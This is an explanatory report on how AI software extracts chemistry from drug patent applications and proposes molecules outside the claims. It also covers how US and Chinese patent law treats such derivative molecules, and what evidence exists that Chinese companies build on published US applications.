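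Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *BioChemInsight*, describe free software that finds the chemical structures drawn in a patent, converts them to text, matches each one to its label (such as "Example 12") and adds the IC50 from the results table. They tested it on 181 patents covering 15 drug targets, and two medicinal chemists checked every activity value. Average accuracy was about 90% each for structures, labels and test results. If the errors were independent, all three would be right for about 73% of compounds (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

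The researchers say the software cuts data preparation from weeks to hours. A person still has to choose the relevant pages, type in the name of each test and review the output. Some errors came from blurred drawings, which the researchers suspect may sometimes be blurred on purpose. Others came from misaligned table cells, which gave one compound another compound's result.

Wang and colleagues also found that the patented compounds overlapped very little with those in ChEMBL, a public database drawn mainly from journals. For newer targets, patents are often published several years before comparable academic papers. This supports Banks's assumption that applications are worth mining, since a competitor can't get much of this information elsewhere.

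Extracted IC50s from different laboratories may not be comparable, because the value measured for a compound can change with the test conditions. *Assay-Aware BindingDB* (2026) points out that two leading extraction systems do not record those conditions. This is less of a problem within a single application, where one laboratory has often run all the tests. But many applicants report only bands, such as "A" for every compound below 10 nanomolar, which hides the differences among the most potent compounds.

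For antibodies and gene therapies, the software starts from the sequence listings instead of drawings. It can line up the sequences from several applications and show where they differ, a technique much older than today's AI. It then has to search the specification to match each sequence to its antibody and find how well that antibody worked.

The software also has to connect each compound to a target or disease. One method counts how often two names appear in the same patents, but it produces many false links. A solvent, for example, may appear in thousands of applications without being the subject of any. In *Summarizing relationships between chemicals, genes, proteins, and diseases in PubChem*, the researchers had to exclude 262 very common chemicals to get useful results. A language model that reads the surrounding text can avoid some of these mistakes.

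### Finding the compounds the applicant values

An applicant doesn't have to announce which compound it plans to take into human trials, so a competitor looks for indirect signs:

- The compound has strong results and went through more tests than the others, especially in animals.
- The applicant made it in a larger quantity.
- A claim names it individually, or covers a particular salt or crystal form of it.
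- Many of the other compounds are small variations on it.

Software can measure the last sign directly. Falaguera and Mestres looked for the most central compound in each patent, meaning the one with the highest similarity to the compound least like it. In one patent, all 128 compounds were close variations on a single structure. Another had 504 compounds with much less in common, so its most central compound is less informative. Automatic extraction also caused errors. In a patent with 1,034 compounds, the software included intermediates, the chemicals used to make the drug.

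A central compound isn't necessarily the best one, and an applicant can make the signs harder to read by testing several compounds equally thoroughly. Kim found that exposed companies reworded their patents after the 1999 Act, which suggests that some applicants would do this.

Falaguera and Mestres also observe that a loosely related set of compounds leaves gaps that someone else could fill. But a patent can claim molecules that nobody has tested. In the example, the claimed family includes the other 8,880 molecules even though nobody has made them.

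### What 120 tested molecules can teach

Suppose the software has extracted all 120 structures and their IC50s correctly. It can then estimate how much each substituent adds to potency. Chemists have done this since the 1960s with a simple formula, in which potency is on a logarithmic scale:

potency = baseline + effect of R1 + effect of R2 + effect of R3

If replacing hydrogen with fluorine at R1 makes the molecule ten times as potent, and a methyl group at R2 triples its potency, the formula predicts that using both will make it thirty times as potent. The software can make this prediction even if the applicant never tested that combination. It can then rank all the untested molecules in the family by predicted potency.

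However, the software has only 120 results from which to estimate the formula's 63 unknowns. With one substituent at each position as the reference, these are a baseline, 19 effects at R1, 14 at R2 and 29 at R3. If the applicant never tested 12 of the options at R3, the software has no direct evidence about those options, which appear in 3,600 (20 × 15 × 12) of the 9,000 molecules.

The formula also assumes that the substituents act independently, which is often untrue because a group that fits well on its own may push another out of place. The claim allows 1,350 pairs of substituents at two positions (300 + 600 + 450). Each of the 120 tested molecules contains three such pairs, so together they cover at most 360. Software can easily miss an activity cliff, where a small change in structure causes a large change in potency, if it lies in an untested region.

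More advanced models can use data on other drugs and the shape of the target, but general language models do not supply this knowledge reliably. In Wang and colleagues' R-GroundBench tests, models that had to use biological activity to choose among four options were right 26% to 28% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The application, including its 120 IC50s, doesn't show whether a molecule will damage the liver, how long it will last in the human body or whether it will help patients.

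### Designing a molecule outside the claims

To avoid the claim, a competitor can use a substituent that isn't on the list. Adding a 31st option at R3 creates 300 new molecules, one for each combination of the listed options at R1 and R2. If the new group resembles a listed one, the existing results offer some guidance on whether it will work.

The competitor can also replace the core, which chemists call scaffold hopping. *Scaffold Hopping with Generative Reinforcement Learning* defines this as finding molecules with the same function but a different core, and lists new patentable structures among its aims. Replacing the core is a much larger change than the "minor modifications" in Banks's letter, and it makes the results for the original 120 a less reliable guide.

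Generative models can propose either kind of change. They learn from large collections of known molecules, write new ones as text and refine them to improve a score, which may reward predicted potency, similarity to the original drug or ease of manufacture. *Target discovery and drug design in the era of artificial intelligence* describes a model that also compared three-dimensional shape and electric charge. For CDK2, a cancer-related protein, the model found replacement cores that an ordinary two-dimensional similarity search would have missed. This is an advance on older patent analysis, which could find related molecules but not generate many new ones.

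Some researchers have included patent status in the score a model receives for each molecule. *AI-driven molecular generation of not-patented pharmaceutical compounds using world open patent data* (Shimizu, Ohta and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that received a reward of 1 for a molecule absent from a database of 10.7 million drug-patent compounds, and 0 for one that was in it. Each 24-hour run produced at least 250,000 usable molecules.

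But the database contained individual compounds, not the full scope of Markush claims. For the hypothetical claim, it might list only the 120 tested molecules, so the other 8,880 would appear unpatented. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* warns that a molecule's absence from a patent database does not mean a company is free to sell it.

A competitor therefore needs to check each proposal against the claims themselves. *Intelligent System for Automated Molecular Patent Infringement Assessment* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes PatentFinder, a system built for this purpose. It extracts the core, matches the proposed molecule's substituents to the variable positions, compares them with the permitted options and checks its reasoning against the patent.

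Researchers tested PatentFinder on 240 pairs of molecules and patents, with answers verified by drug-discovery experts. Many of the molecules outside the patents' claims differed from covered ones by only a few atoms, as a competitor's design might. PatentFinder correctly classified 84% of the covered molecules and 85% of those outside the claims. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working alone from the patent's text and images, correctly classified 99% of the covered molecules but only 32% of the others, because it labeled most molecules as covered.

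If a generator proposed 1,000 molecules and the claim covered 300 of them, PatentFinder would clear about 640, based on its error rates, and roughly 50 of those would fall within the claim. That accuracy is good enough to narrow a list but not to justify spending millions of dollars on trials. The system dates from 2024 and used models that are now old, so a current version would probably do better.

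Even an accurate reading of the claims can go out of date if they change during examination, or if the owner later seeks new claims to other things the specification describes. A competitor therefore has to check the claims again. It must also consider the separate legal question of whether its own molecule can be patented.

### What AI speeds up

Companies can now buy or assemble most of this pipeline. *Bohrium + SciMaster* (2025) describes PharmMaster, a product already in production that reads patents, reconstructs Markush claims, combines test results from several patents and checks proposed molecules against the claims.

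Software saves the most time in reading documents and sorting them by importance. BioChemInsight saves weeks of data preparation, and a San Francisco company reports in *LLM-Based Agents for Competitive Landscape Mapping in Drug Asset Due Diligence* (2025) that its software cut an investment analyst's survey of competing drugs from two and a half days to about three hours. The software found 83% of the competing drugs in a test, so a careful analyst would still have to look for the rest.

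AI also proposes molecules far faster than chemists can make them. Researchers still have to synthesize each molecule, test it against the target, check its safety in animals and run human trials. *Harnessing Machine Learning for Accelerated Drug Discovery* recommends treating a new molecular core as a hypothesis, because it may bind differently, affect other proteins or be impractical to make. The paper advises testing a small group of related molecules before relying on the design.

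This limits how much time a competitor can gain. Saving two months of reading and design with AI would shorten a ten-year development program by less than 2%. A head start on a single drug comes mainly from faster laboratory work, trials and approval.

AI makes more difference when a company wants to watch many targets at once. It can process every new drug patent application in the week it appears, compare it with earlier ones and pick out the few that deserve a chemist's attention. Its main effect is probably to let more companies follow more inventions, which fits Banks's concern about the scale of the practice better than his concern about speed.

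### Who uses these tools

All of this also happens outside China. According to *Exploring SureChEMBL from a drug discovery perspective*, medicinal chemists routinely use patents to keep their own candidates outside competitors' claims. Shimizu and colleagues worked mainly at Japanese research institutions. The researchers behind a 2026 program that generates close variations on known drugs include employees of Nxera Pharma in Britain and Structure Therapeutics in California (Dai, Tyzack and colleagues, *ANNalog*, 2026). Patent examiners, including those at the USPTO, use similar search methods to find prior art.

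Chinese companies are developing these tools too. Several of PatentFinder's authors, including one of its two lead researchers, worked at DP Technology in Beijing. BioChemInsight comes closer to what Banks describes, because its authors include employees of two Hangzhou companies, the drug company Huadong Medicine and the biotech company VicrobX. Its authors ran the software on real drug patents and presented it as a way to find and improve drug candidates.

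Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the 181 patents were American, and they don't report that Huadong used the extracted data to design a drug or file a patent. Shi and colleagues tested PatentFinder on a benchmark, not in a company's drug program. These studies show that Chinese companies can mine US applications with AI, but neither documents a company doing so to produce a derivative patent.

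## When a modified drug can be patented and sold

A company that works from a competitor's patent application can patent its own molecule only if the molecule differs enough from what is already public. Even with that patent, it cannot sell the molecule if doing so would infringe another company's patent. Banks mentions neither requirement in his letter.

### How publication blocks copyists

Under title 35 of the U.S. Code, any printed publication from before the priority date counts as prior art, wherever it appeared. Similarly, Article 22 of China's patent law, translated in China Justice Observer's *Patent Law of China (2020)* (2020), requires novelty and inventiveness over all technology known to the public in China or abroad before the filing date. Inventiveness is the Chinese counterpart of non-obviousness.

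In the earlier example, publication in July 2027 reveals the US company's compounds to rivals, but it also stops anyone who files later from validly patenting those compounds or obvious variations on them. The whole specification counts as prior art, including anything the company never claims, and this applies in China even if the company never seeks a patent there.

Publication also restricts the company's later filings. If its chemists find a better molecule in 2029, the company has to show that it isn't obvious from its own 2026 application. US law gives inventors a one-year grace period for their own disclosures. China's grace period lasts six months and covers only a few situations, such as a leak or a presentation at certain conferences.

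### Earlier applications that are still secret

The two countries treat filed but unpublished applications differently. Suppose a Chinese company applies to patent a close variation of the molecule in March 2027, four months before the US company's application becomes public.

In the United States, once the USPTO publishes the earlier application or grants a patent on it, examiners treat it as prior art from the date of the first filing that describes the molecule. They can use it to reject the Chinese company's variation as obvious, even though the company could not have read it in March 2027.

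China gives such an application less weight. *The Secret Prior Art Trap* (Wang, 2026) explains that China's patent office, CNIPA, uses it only to test novelty, and only if it has effect in China. An international (PCT) application qualifies once it has entered the Chinese national phase and CNIPA has published it. The Chinese company could therefore patent its variation in China even if the variation is obvious, provided it is not the same molecule. Most countries outside the United States also test only novelty in this situation, according to IPWatchdog's *Global U.S. Patent Standing Falls Due to Judicially-Created Patent Law*.

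CNIPA also checks dates closely. Wang describes an image-encoding application, filed on 5 June 2019, that an examiner rejected because of two earlier PCT applications. On appeal, CNIPA's re-examination board replaced both with their Chinese versions and traced each passage to the priority document that supported it. One blocked the new application, but only through material dating from 12 April 2019. The other did not block it because the part that was early enough did not describe the same invention.

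This gap in Chinese law helps companies that are working on the same target independently or have learned something through a leak, but not companies that mine published applications, since they have nothing to mine until publication. The gap would matter a great deal, though, if the United States responded to Banks by keeping applications secret for longer.

Suppose the US company files only in the United States and requests nonpublication. Its application stays secret until the USPTO grants the patent in May 2029, and it never has effect in China. A Chinese company that independently develops the same molecule in January 2029 could patent it in China and keep the US company out of the Chinese market. Publication in July 2027 would have prevented this. If the USPTO rejected the application without publishing it, the application would not become prior art in the United States either.

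Keeping applications secret until grant would therefore hide the chemistry for another 22 months, but it would also stop them from blocking other people's patents in China during that time. Little would change for a company that files under the PCT.

### Three rival molecules

The hypothetical claim from the previous section covers 9,000 molecules, of which the US company made and tested 120. Suppose both the USPTO and CNIPA eventually grant this claim. A Chinese company reads the US company's application and, in January 2029, files a patent application on a molecule of its own.

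| Rival's molecule | Can the rival patent it? | Can the rival sell it in the United States and China? | Can it sell where the US company has no patent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 120 in the application | No | No, unless it gets a license | Yes |
| One of the other 8,880 inside the claim | Possibly, if it has an advantage that the application did not suggest | No, unless it gets a license | Yes |
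| A molecule with a 31st option at R3, outside the claim | Possibly, but less likely the closer the new group is to a listed one | Probably | Yes |

The answers in the table assume that no third company has a relevant patent and that a drug regulator approves the product.

The Chinese company can't patent any of the 120 molecules the application names, in either country, because they aren't new. AWA's *China amends Guidelines for Patent Examination* (2021) describes how CNIPA revised its novelty test for chemical compounds in January 2021. A compound isn't new if a skilled reader would consider it disclosed by the name, formula or other structural information in an earlier document. The applicant can overcome this only by proving that nobody could have obtained the compound before the filing date.

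The Chinese company might still patent something new about the molecule, such as a better way to make it. In the United States, it could also patent a new medical use. Neither patent would let it sell the molecule while the original patent was in force.

**An unnamed molecule inside the claim.** An inventor who selects one molecule from a known family and shows that it has special value has made what patent lawyers call a selection invention. A formula that covers thousands of molecules usually doesn't count as disclosing each one, so most of the 8,880 would still be new.

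Obviousness is the harder test. Under the 2021 guidelines, a CNIPA examiner finds the closest known compound, works out what problem the change in structure actually solves, and asks whether the prior art suggested that change as a solution. If the Chinese company merely combined two chemical groups that the US company's results had shown to be helpful, the examiner can cite those results as evidence that the change was obvious. The Chinese company has a better case if its molecule stays in the body for a day instead of two hours and nothing in the US application suggested this.

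Before 2021, CNIPA required a compound structurally similar to a known one to have an unexpected use or effect to be patented. AWA describes the removal of this fixed requirement as a relaxation that applicants would welcome. The change also helps American drug companies in China, but it supports Banks's argument to some extent because Chinese companies can now patent modified molecules there more easily.

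A molecule with a 31st option at R3 falls just outside the claim and is new, but the original application is still prior art against it. The smallest changes are the least likely to be patentable. Mondaq's *The Supreme Court Clearly Put Forward Criteria of Amendments to Markush-Type Claims* gives the example of replacing chlorine with fluorine, which usually produces a compound with similar structure and properties. A skilled chemist who sees the first compound would readily think of the second. Applicants use Markush claims to cover such substitutes from the start.

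If the US company listed chlorine at R3 and forgot fluorine, the Chinese company would probably fail to get a patent on the fluorine version but might be free to sell it. Without a patent, it couldn't stop other companies from selling the same molecule. The US company might still be able to block sales, because courts in both countries can extend a claim to close equivalents of what it lists. The US company may also be able to add a claim to the fluorine version if its original specification mentioned that option.

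### Whether AI makes a modified molecule easier to patent

The way an applicant found its invention does not help or hurt its case for a US patent. Section 103 provides that "Patentability shall not be negated by the manner in which the invention was made". A molecule that software finds in an afternoon must pass the same obviousness test as one that takes a chemist five years to find.

However, AI predicts a new molecule's behavior most reliably when it follows the pattern in published results, which is also when an examiner has the best grounds for calling the molecule obvious. If software uses the simple formula in the previous section to predict a more potent compound, a skilled chemist could have done the same calculation. A sudden, unexplained jump in potency would make a stronger case for a patent, but software can easily fail to predict one.

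Applicants also need evidence. CNIPA examiners consider experimental data submitted after filing, but only to support an effect that a skilled reader could already find in the application. A company that applies to patent a thousand computer-generated molecules without testing any would struggle to support its claims later with laboratory results.

A rival that does find a valuable selection can stop the original owner from selling it. Suppose one of the 8,880 unnamed molecules turns out to be safer than all of the 120, and the Chinese company patents it first. The US company then needs the Chinese company's permission to sell it, even though its own claim covers the molecule. This is probably the most serious harm a derivative patent can do by itself, and the rival can do it without bringing a drug to market.

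The US company can challenge such a patent. Under Article 45 of the Chinese law, anyone may ask CNIPA to declare a granted patent invalid, and the company could use its own published application as evidence that the molecule was obvious. But the challenge will probably fail if the molecule has a real and unexpected advantage.

### A patent does not give permission to sell

A patent does not give its owner the right to use the invention if doing so would infringe someone else's patent. The Chinese company in this example could own a valid patent on an unnamed molecule and still infringe the US company's broader patent by selling that molecule. Each company can then block the other from selling it, so they often have a reason to exchange licenses.

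Under Article 56 of China's patent law, CNIPA may resolve this deadlock by granting the owner of the later patent a compulsory license to use the earlier one, even if the earlier owner objects. The later invention must be a major technological advance of remarkable economic significance. Its owner must first have sought a license on reasonable terms, and must pay a reasonable royalty. The license is not exclusive and is mainly for supplying the Chinese market. If CNIPA grants one, the owner of the earlier patent can request a license to the later invention in return.

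A slight modification would be unlikely to meet that standard, but a much better drug could. The US company would then receive royalties instead of keeping its competitor out.

Regulatory approval doesn't give a company permission to infringe a patent either. A drug regulator decides whether a medicine is safe and effective enough to sell. If the Chinese company wins approval in China for one of the 9,000 molecules before the US company finishes its trials, the US company can still sue under its Chinese patent, even if it has no product of its own on the market.

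One risk of waiting is a compulsory license. Article 53 allows one if, once three years have passed since grant and four since filing, the owner has not used its patent sufficiently and has no justified reason. A patent granted in China in 2030 would reach that point in 2033, three years before the US company expects to sell its drug. Ongoing clinical trials would presumably be a justified reason, but the article doesn't define the term.

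### Where each patent applies

Under the U.S. Code's *Infringement of patent* section, a company infringes a US patent by making, using, selling or offering to sell the invention in the United States, or by importing it. A Chinese company that makes the molecule in Suzhou and sells it in Shanghai doesn't infringe the US patent, however closely it followed the application, unless it also ships the drug to a customer in Chicago.

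The same section prohibits importing a product made abroad by a manufacturing process that a US patent protects. Patent owners could not otherwise stop these imports. The rule no longer applies if later processing materially changes the product, or if the product becomes a minor part of something else.

The US company therefore needs a Chinese patent to stop sales in China. Article 11 of China's patent law gives patent owners similar rights over manufacture, sale and import for business purposes. A court may award up to five times the usual damages if the infringement is intentional and serious. Owners can also request payment for use of the invention between the application's publication and the patent's grant, much as they can in the United States.

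A long development program uses up much of a patent's life, but China can extend patents on new drugs to make up for some of the lost time. Its 2020 patent law amendments, published by WIPO, allow an extension of up to five years, as long as the patent lasts no more than 14 years after the drug's approval in China.

### Research before the drug goes on sale

Reading an application and designing a molecule on a computer don't infringe a patent on the molecule, because nobody has made or used it. Making and testing it could infringe, but the United States and China both exempt much of the work that leads to regulatory approval.

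Under US law, using a patented invention does not infringe the patent if the use is "reasonably related" to developing and submitting information to a drug regulator. In *Merck v. Integra*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2005) applied this exemption to laboratory and animal studies as well as human trials. A company must have a reasonable basis to believe that the compound could lead to a submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and its experiments must produce relevant information. The exemption can apply even if the company never submits the compound for approval.

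Courts have read the exemption broadly. Klarquist's *Patent Defenses* describes a 2024 case brought by Edwards Lifesciences, in which a competitor's employee carried two sample products into the United States for a medical conference. The competitor wanted to recruit doctors for trials it would need for FDA approval. The samples never left the employee's bag, and the appeals court ruled two to one that importing them was not infringement.

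Article 75 of the Chinese law exempts the use of a patent solely for scientific research and experiments. It also lets a company make, use or import a patented drug to produce the information that regulators require, and it protects a supplier that makes or imports the drug for that company.

The Chinese company can therefore take an unnamed molecule from the claimed family through much of its testing in both countries without infringing, but the exemption doesn't let it sell the drug while the patent lasts. The US company may know exactly what its rival is doing and still have to wait until the product is close to launch before it can sue.

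Even an application for approval may not give the patent owner grounds to sue. In the United States, applying for approval of a generic, or of certain other drugs that rely on existing data, counts as infringement if a patent covers the drug. A new molecule normally needs a full application with its own trial results, and the statute doesn't list that kind of application as infringement. In China, Article 76 lets the parties ask a court or CNIPA during drug approval whether a product falls within a patent, and the regulator may suspend approval based on a court ruling.

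### Why derivation proceedings do not help

Inventors who believe that someone else took their invention and filed first can request a derivation proceeding. The USPTO's Patent Trial and Appeal Board then decides whether the inventor named in the earlier application got the idea from the person making the complaint. The procedure doesn't cover anyone who files after the complaining inventor's application is published, so it is not a remedy for scraping published applications.

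The U.S. Code's *Derivation proceedings* section applies only when the alleged copier has the earlier effective filing date. A company that finds a molecule in a published application necessarily files later than the original applicant. The original applicant does not need to prove copying, because its application counts as prior art against the later one.

The two inventions must also be the same or substantially the same. The USPTO interprets this as "patentably indistinct" in its 2012 rule, *Derivation Proceedings*, so a modified molecule that deserves its own patent would fall outside the procedure. The applicant must usually file a petition within one year after the other side's claim becomes public.

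Derivation proceedings could help against a leak. If a Chinese contractor learned of the molecule in 2025 and applied for a patent on it before the US company did, the US company could try to show that it had conceived the invention and communicated it to the contractor. The appeals court set out this test in August 2025 in *Global Health Solutions v. Selner*, its first precedential decision on derivation under the current law, according to White & Case's *The Federal Circuit clarifies AIA derivation standards*. Global Health Solutions lost because Marc Selner, the podiatrist it accused, had conceived the invention independently.

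### Broad claims on antibodies

How much a rival must change a drug to avoid infringing depends on how broad a claim the original owner can get. For ordinary drug molecules, a Markush claim can cover thousands of structures. Antibodies are much larger, and companies used to try to claim them by their function, so that one patent would cover every antibody with the same effect.

The US Supreme Court limited this approach in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023). Amgen had claimed all antibodies that attach to certain parts of PCSK9, a protein that affects cholesterol, and stop it from working. Its patents gave the sequences of 26 such antibodies, but the claims potentially covered millions. The court held the claims invalid because Amgen had not taught skilled scientists how to make and use the whole class without unreasonable experimentation. Gray (2026) cites the decision in *Open-Ended Sequence Claims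 at CNIPA* as a limit on broad claims that define a group by its function.

A company can still patent the particular antibodies it has made, and sometimes a wider group if it shows what the members have in common. But it can rarely claim every antibody that blocks a target. That leaves room for competitors of any nationality to develop others that block the same target.

CNIPA can be stricter about biological sequences. Applicants often claim a molecule "comprising" a given sequence, which covers that sequence plus anything attached to it. Gray writes that CNIPA examiners routinely object to this wording because small changes to a sequence can have unpredictable effects, and the claim would include countless untested variants. Examiners press applicants to write "consisting of" instead, which covers only the stated sequence. If a US company accepts such a claim on a protein of 200 amino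 acids, a rival that adds one more at the end may avoid infringing it in China while infringing a broader claim in the United States.

Some broader claims survive. CNIPA generally accepts a claim to an antibody that comprises a specified set of six CDRs, the short segments that bind the target, because the rest of an antibody is well known and varies little. In 2022, Alnylam Pharmaceuticals also kept an amended, open-ended claim to a double-stranded RNA molecule. The specification had defined how much the two strands could mismatch and what their ends could look like.

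For other sequences, Gray advises applicants to include the following when they first file in the United States:

- the shortest part of the sequence that still works, with a limit on total length;
- rules for what someone may add to either end;
- examples of mutants, with results showing that they remain active.

An applicant can't add this material after the priority date. A company worried about Chinese copying therefore faces a difficult choice, because to get a broader patent in China it has to put more working variants and test results into its US application, where a competitor's software can read them too.

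### When the original owner has no remedy

A Chinese company can sell the exact molecule described in a US company's published application in a country where the US company never obtained a patent. It can also sell the molecule in China if the US company lets its Chinese application lapse or CNIPA rejects it. The publication still prevents the Chinese company from patenting the molecule, but not from selling it.

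A patent owner can also disclose more than it protects. If the specification describes a useful group of compounds that the owner never claims, competitors may use them once the owner can no longer add claims. A molecule well outside the claims with its own unexpected benefits is safer still for a competitor, which can both patent and sell it.

The owner's position is weakest when the most valuable thing in the application is the drug's target. For example, a US company might discover that blocking a protein slows a disease and include convincing animal results in its application. Article 25 of China's patent law excludes scientific discoveries and methods of treatment from patents. US law doesn't allow a patent on a natural protein's role in disease either, although it allows some claims to treatment methods. The company can therefore patent its own molecules but not the target.

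A Chinese company can then design an unrelated molecule that acts on the same protein, run its own trials and reach the market first. It avoids years of searching for a target and owes the US company nothing. This is ordinary fast following, and neither a stricter obviousness test nor a broader derivation proceeding would prevent it.

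## The evidence that Chinese companies build on US patent applications

Banks gives no example of a Chinese company that took a drug idea from a US patent application. Several people in the drug industry had described something similar before he wrote, and their accounts are the best available support for his claim. Most of these people described fast following on a drug target, which patent law permits, and none reported that a Chinese company used AI to do it.

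### Who has made the claim

Scott Gottlieb, who ran the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2017 to 2019, made the most specific version of the claim in the health news outlet STAT on 6 May 2025. He wrote that Chinese companies scour US patents for biological targets that American laboratories have discovered, then make their own drugs against them. Some of these drugs are copies of American compounds with superficial changes, he wrote, and others are meant to improve on the original. He wrote that a Chinese drug usually follows "only a few months" after a US team patents a new target.

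Gottlieb gives no source for that figure, names no target, drug or company, and doesn't say what he counts as a drug. Chemists could plausibly make a first active molecule against a known target in a few months, but animal safety studies and human trials take far longer.

He does cite related figures. The investment bank Jefferies found that large American drug companies had spent more than $4.2 billion in a year on compounds from China. Someone inside the FDA process told him that Chinese companies had originally made nearly three-quarters of the new small-molecule cancer drugs submitted for US trials. Both figures concern where chemists made the compounds. They could have made them in China whether the idea came from a US patent, a journal or their company's own research.

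Gottlieb is a partner at the venture capital firm New Enterprise Associates and sits on the boards of Pfizer and Illumina. He wanted the FDA to make early human trials easier and proposed no change to patents. He later wrote that China has "only a policy edge" and that the United States should not obstruct the flow of intellectual property across borders. One reason, he said at a meeting in September 2025, is that such barriers could limit Americans' access to new foreign treatments (RAPS, *Gottlieb calls for FDA reform, investment to counter Chinese medical innovation*).

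Francisco Gimenez, a partner at the venture capital firm 8VC, made a similar argument to the House Select Committee on China on 18 March 2026. In *The Coming Crisis in US Biopharma Research*, Gimenez (2026) said that the first-to-file system forces American start-ups to reveal the exact chemistry of their drugs early. Many of them also hire Chinese contract research organizations (CROs), which run experiments for other companies. He argued that Chinese competitors therefore have "both the public blueprints and the inside laboratory knowledge" to engineer better versions.

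Gimenez offered no case or data to support this. He called himself "not the most qualified voice" because his firm does no direct work with the Chinese industry, and he said that people with direct experience were unwilling to risk their business by testifying. Their reluctance could explain why so little evidence is public, but it left the committee with a second-hand account from an investor in competing American companies.

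Dean Farmer, a lawyer who advises small and midsize biotechs on patents, told Fierce Biotech in 2026 that he kept seeing competitors "showing up before they should have been able to". He listed clues that companies give away, including conference abstracts, executives' remarks, entries in the federal trials database and hiring patterns. One client's chief executive accidentally named an unpatented drug in a conference talk, and a competitor filed a patent on a similar one soon afterwards. Farmer could not say that the remark caused the filing, and Fierce Biotech's article doesn't identify the competitor as Chinese.

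Farmer sometimes tells clients to file a cheap patent application on a program they plan to drop, to mislead fast followers. The advice makes sense only if rivals read applications. He also said that the research strategy at a fund where he once worked included monitoring competitors and filing early patents based on signals, "even without knowing the exact chemistry". This is the closest these accounts come to a first-hand description of what Banks alleges, but Farmer doesn't connect it with China.

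David Li runs Meliora Therapeutics, an American cancer drug company. In *How the US Can Continue to Lead As China Rises*, Li (2025) wrote that over the previous 12 to 18 months there seemed to be a Chinese competitor for every target his company explored. He is closer to the competition than Gimenez, but he doesn't say how the Chinese companies chose their targets.

One person made a stronger claim to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, saying that every innovative US biotech has a "shadow" Chinese firm working to replicate its research at lower cost. The commission's staff could not verify this and suggested that the Government Accountability Office or the FDA's inspector general might study it. The commission takes a hard line on Chinese biotechnology, so it had no obvious reason to play down evidence of copying.

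Fear of being copied can keep a company from funding and scientific contacts even if nobody copies it. OODA Loop's *U.S. Biotechs Are Keeping More Secrets to Beat Copycats in China* describes Steve Potts, whose company, Breakthru Medicine, is developing cancer drugs. He won't pitch to venture capital firms and hasn't presented at academic conferences, because he worries that a Chinese company could beat him to market. If he wants patents in Europe or Asia, though, his applications will still become public at 18 months.

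### The CD24 case

Omar Khalil of Santé Ventures, an early-stage investor, gave Fierce Biotech the example of CD24, a protein on the surface of cancer cells. In 2019, the Stanford researcher Irv Weissman published a paper in *Nature* that described CD24 as a promising target for cancer treatment. The protein attaches to a receptor on macrophages, immune cells that engulf other cells, and signals them not to attack the cancer cell. An antibody that blocks CD24 should therefore let the macrophages attack.

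Pheast Therapeutics, an American company that grew out of Weissman's work, began the first human trial of its CD24 antibody in April 2025. Antengene, a Shanghai company, already had its own CD24 antibody in trials. The FDA cleared Antengene's trial in May 2023, according to Pharma Focus Asia's *Antengene Announces Clearance of U.S. IND for the Phase I Trial* (2023). Antengene (2023) announced in December 2023 that doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had treated the first patient, about 16 months before Pheast's trial began.

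This is the outcome Banks fears, in which a Chinese company overtakes the American company built on the original research. But the details don't fit his explanation well:

- **The source was a journal paper.** Khalil doesn't mention a patent application. If Stanford filed one shortly before the paper came out, it would have stayed secret for about another 18 months, while anyone could read *Nature*.
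- **The delay was years.** More than three years passed between the paper and the FDA's clearance of Antengene's trial. Gottlieb's "few months" refers to making a drug and not to testing it in people, so the case doesn't disprove his figure, but it gives it no support either.
- **Antengene ran the trial in the United States.** All four sites were American, so the company did not get its lead from quick trial approval or cheap recruitment in China.
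- **Antengene says it discovered the antibody itself.** Khalil doesn't allege that it is a modified version of Pheast's.

Neither Antengene's announcement nor Khalil's account mentions AI. Antengene may have gotten ahead because it started earlier or worked faster in the laboratory, or because Pheast had trouble raising money or took longer to find an antibody it liked. A lead at this stage also doesn't show which drug will reach the market, because the trial was mainly meant to test safety and find a suitable dose.

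Academic researchers who want patents outside the United States generally have to file before they publish, and their paper often comes out while the application is still secret. Changing the USPTO's publication rules would not hide a discovery that the paper has already disclosed.

### The missing measurement

No publicly documented case appears to trace a Chinese drug to a published US application. Part of the reason may be that an American company usually has no grounds for a lawsuit that would force a rival to hand over its research records. Reading an application does not infringe a patent, and both countries exempt much of the later testing from infringement.

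No study seems to have measured how quickly Chinese companies follow a US application. Researchers could do this by taking US applications that first disclose a target or a family of compounds, noting when each became public, and finding the next patent filing or trial on the same target. If Chinese filings clustered in the months after publication more than European, Japanese or American ones did, that would support Gottlieb. Any filing made before publication must have had another source, such as a conference talk or independent research. Researchers would also have to check for journal papers on the same work.

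The closest measurement covers all technologies and doesn't single out Chinese companies. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2018), in *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers*, an earlier version of their study of the 1999 Act, found that the wait for follow-on citations fell by 12% to 20%.

### How a late starter can catch up

A Chinese company that works from a published application starts at least 18 months behind. It can make up that time if it gets a drug into human trials much faster than its American competitor.

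Waiting for government approval used to slow Chinese companies down. According to ITIF's *China’s Burgeoning Biopharmaceutical Competitiveness Demands a US Response* (2026), the time needed to win approval for human trials fell from 501 days to 87. In 2018, China's drug regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), introduced implied approval, which lets a company start its trial if the regulator raises no objection within a set period. Bollyky (2026) told a House committee that the reforms cut the wait from years to months and then to weeks.

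According to Fierce Biotech, the review period has since dropped from 60 days to 30. As Kolchinsky and Cameron (2026), in *The paradox of biotech protectionism*, point out, the FDA also allows itself 30 days. (China counts working days, so its limit is closer to six weeks.) The official review is therefore no longer where China gains time. The differences now come before and after it:

- **Animal tests.** Gimenez estimates that the FDA's requirements for safety tests in animals delay early research by 12 to 18 months. Gottlieb adds that the agency sometimes wants doses up to 500 times higher than any patient would receive.
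- **Recruitment.** The Asia Society, as cited by Fierce Biotech, found that Chinese biotechs recruit patients two to three times faster than American ones. Kolchinsky and Cameron attribute this to large hospitals with 5 to 10 times the patient density of US academic centers. Bollyky describes specialized hospitals that can each enroll hundreds of patients.
- **Cost.** Estimates of the saving range from 30–50% (Gimenez) to 50–60% (the data company GlobalData).

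Doctors at Chinese hospitals also run many investigator-initiated trials. Because a doctor rather than a drug company starts the trial, it avoids some of the rules for company-sponsored research. The trial also gives the company an early indication of whether its drug is safe and works. Kolchinsky and Cameron acknowledge that some of these trials have had problems with consent and oversight, and that the FDA sometimes asks for another study before it will accept the drug for US testing.

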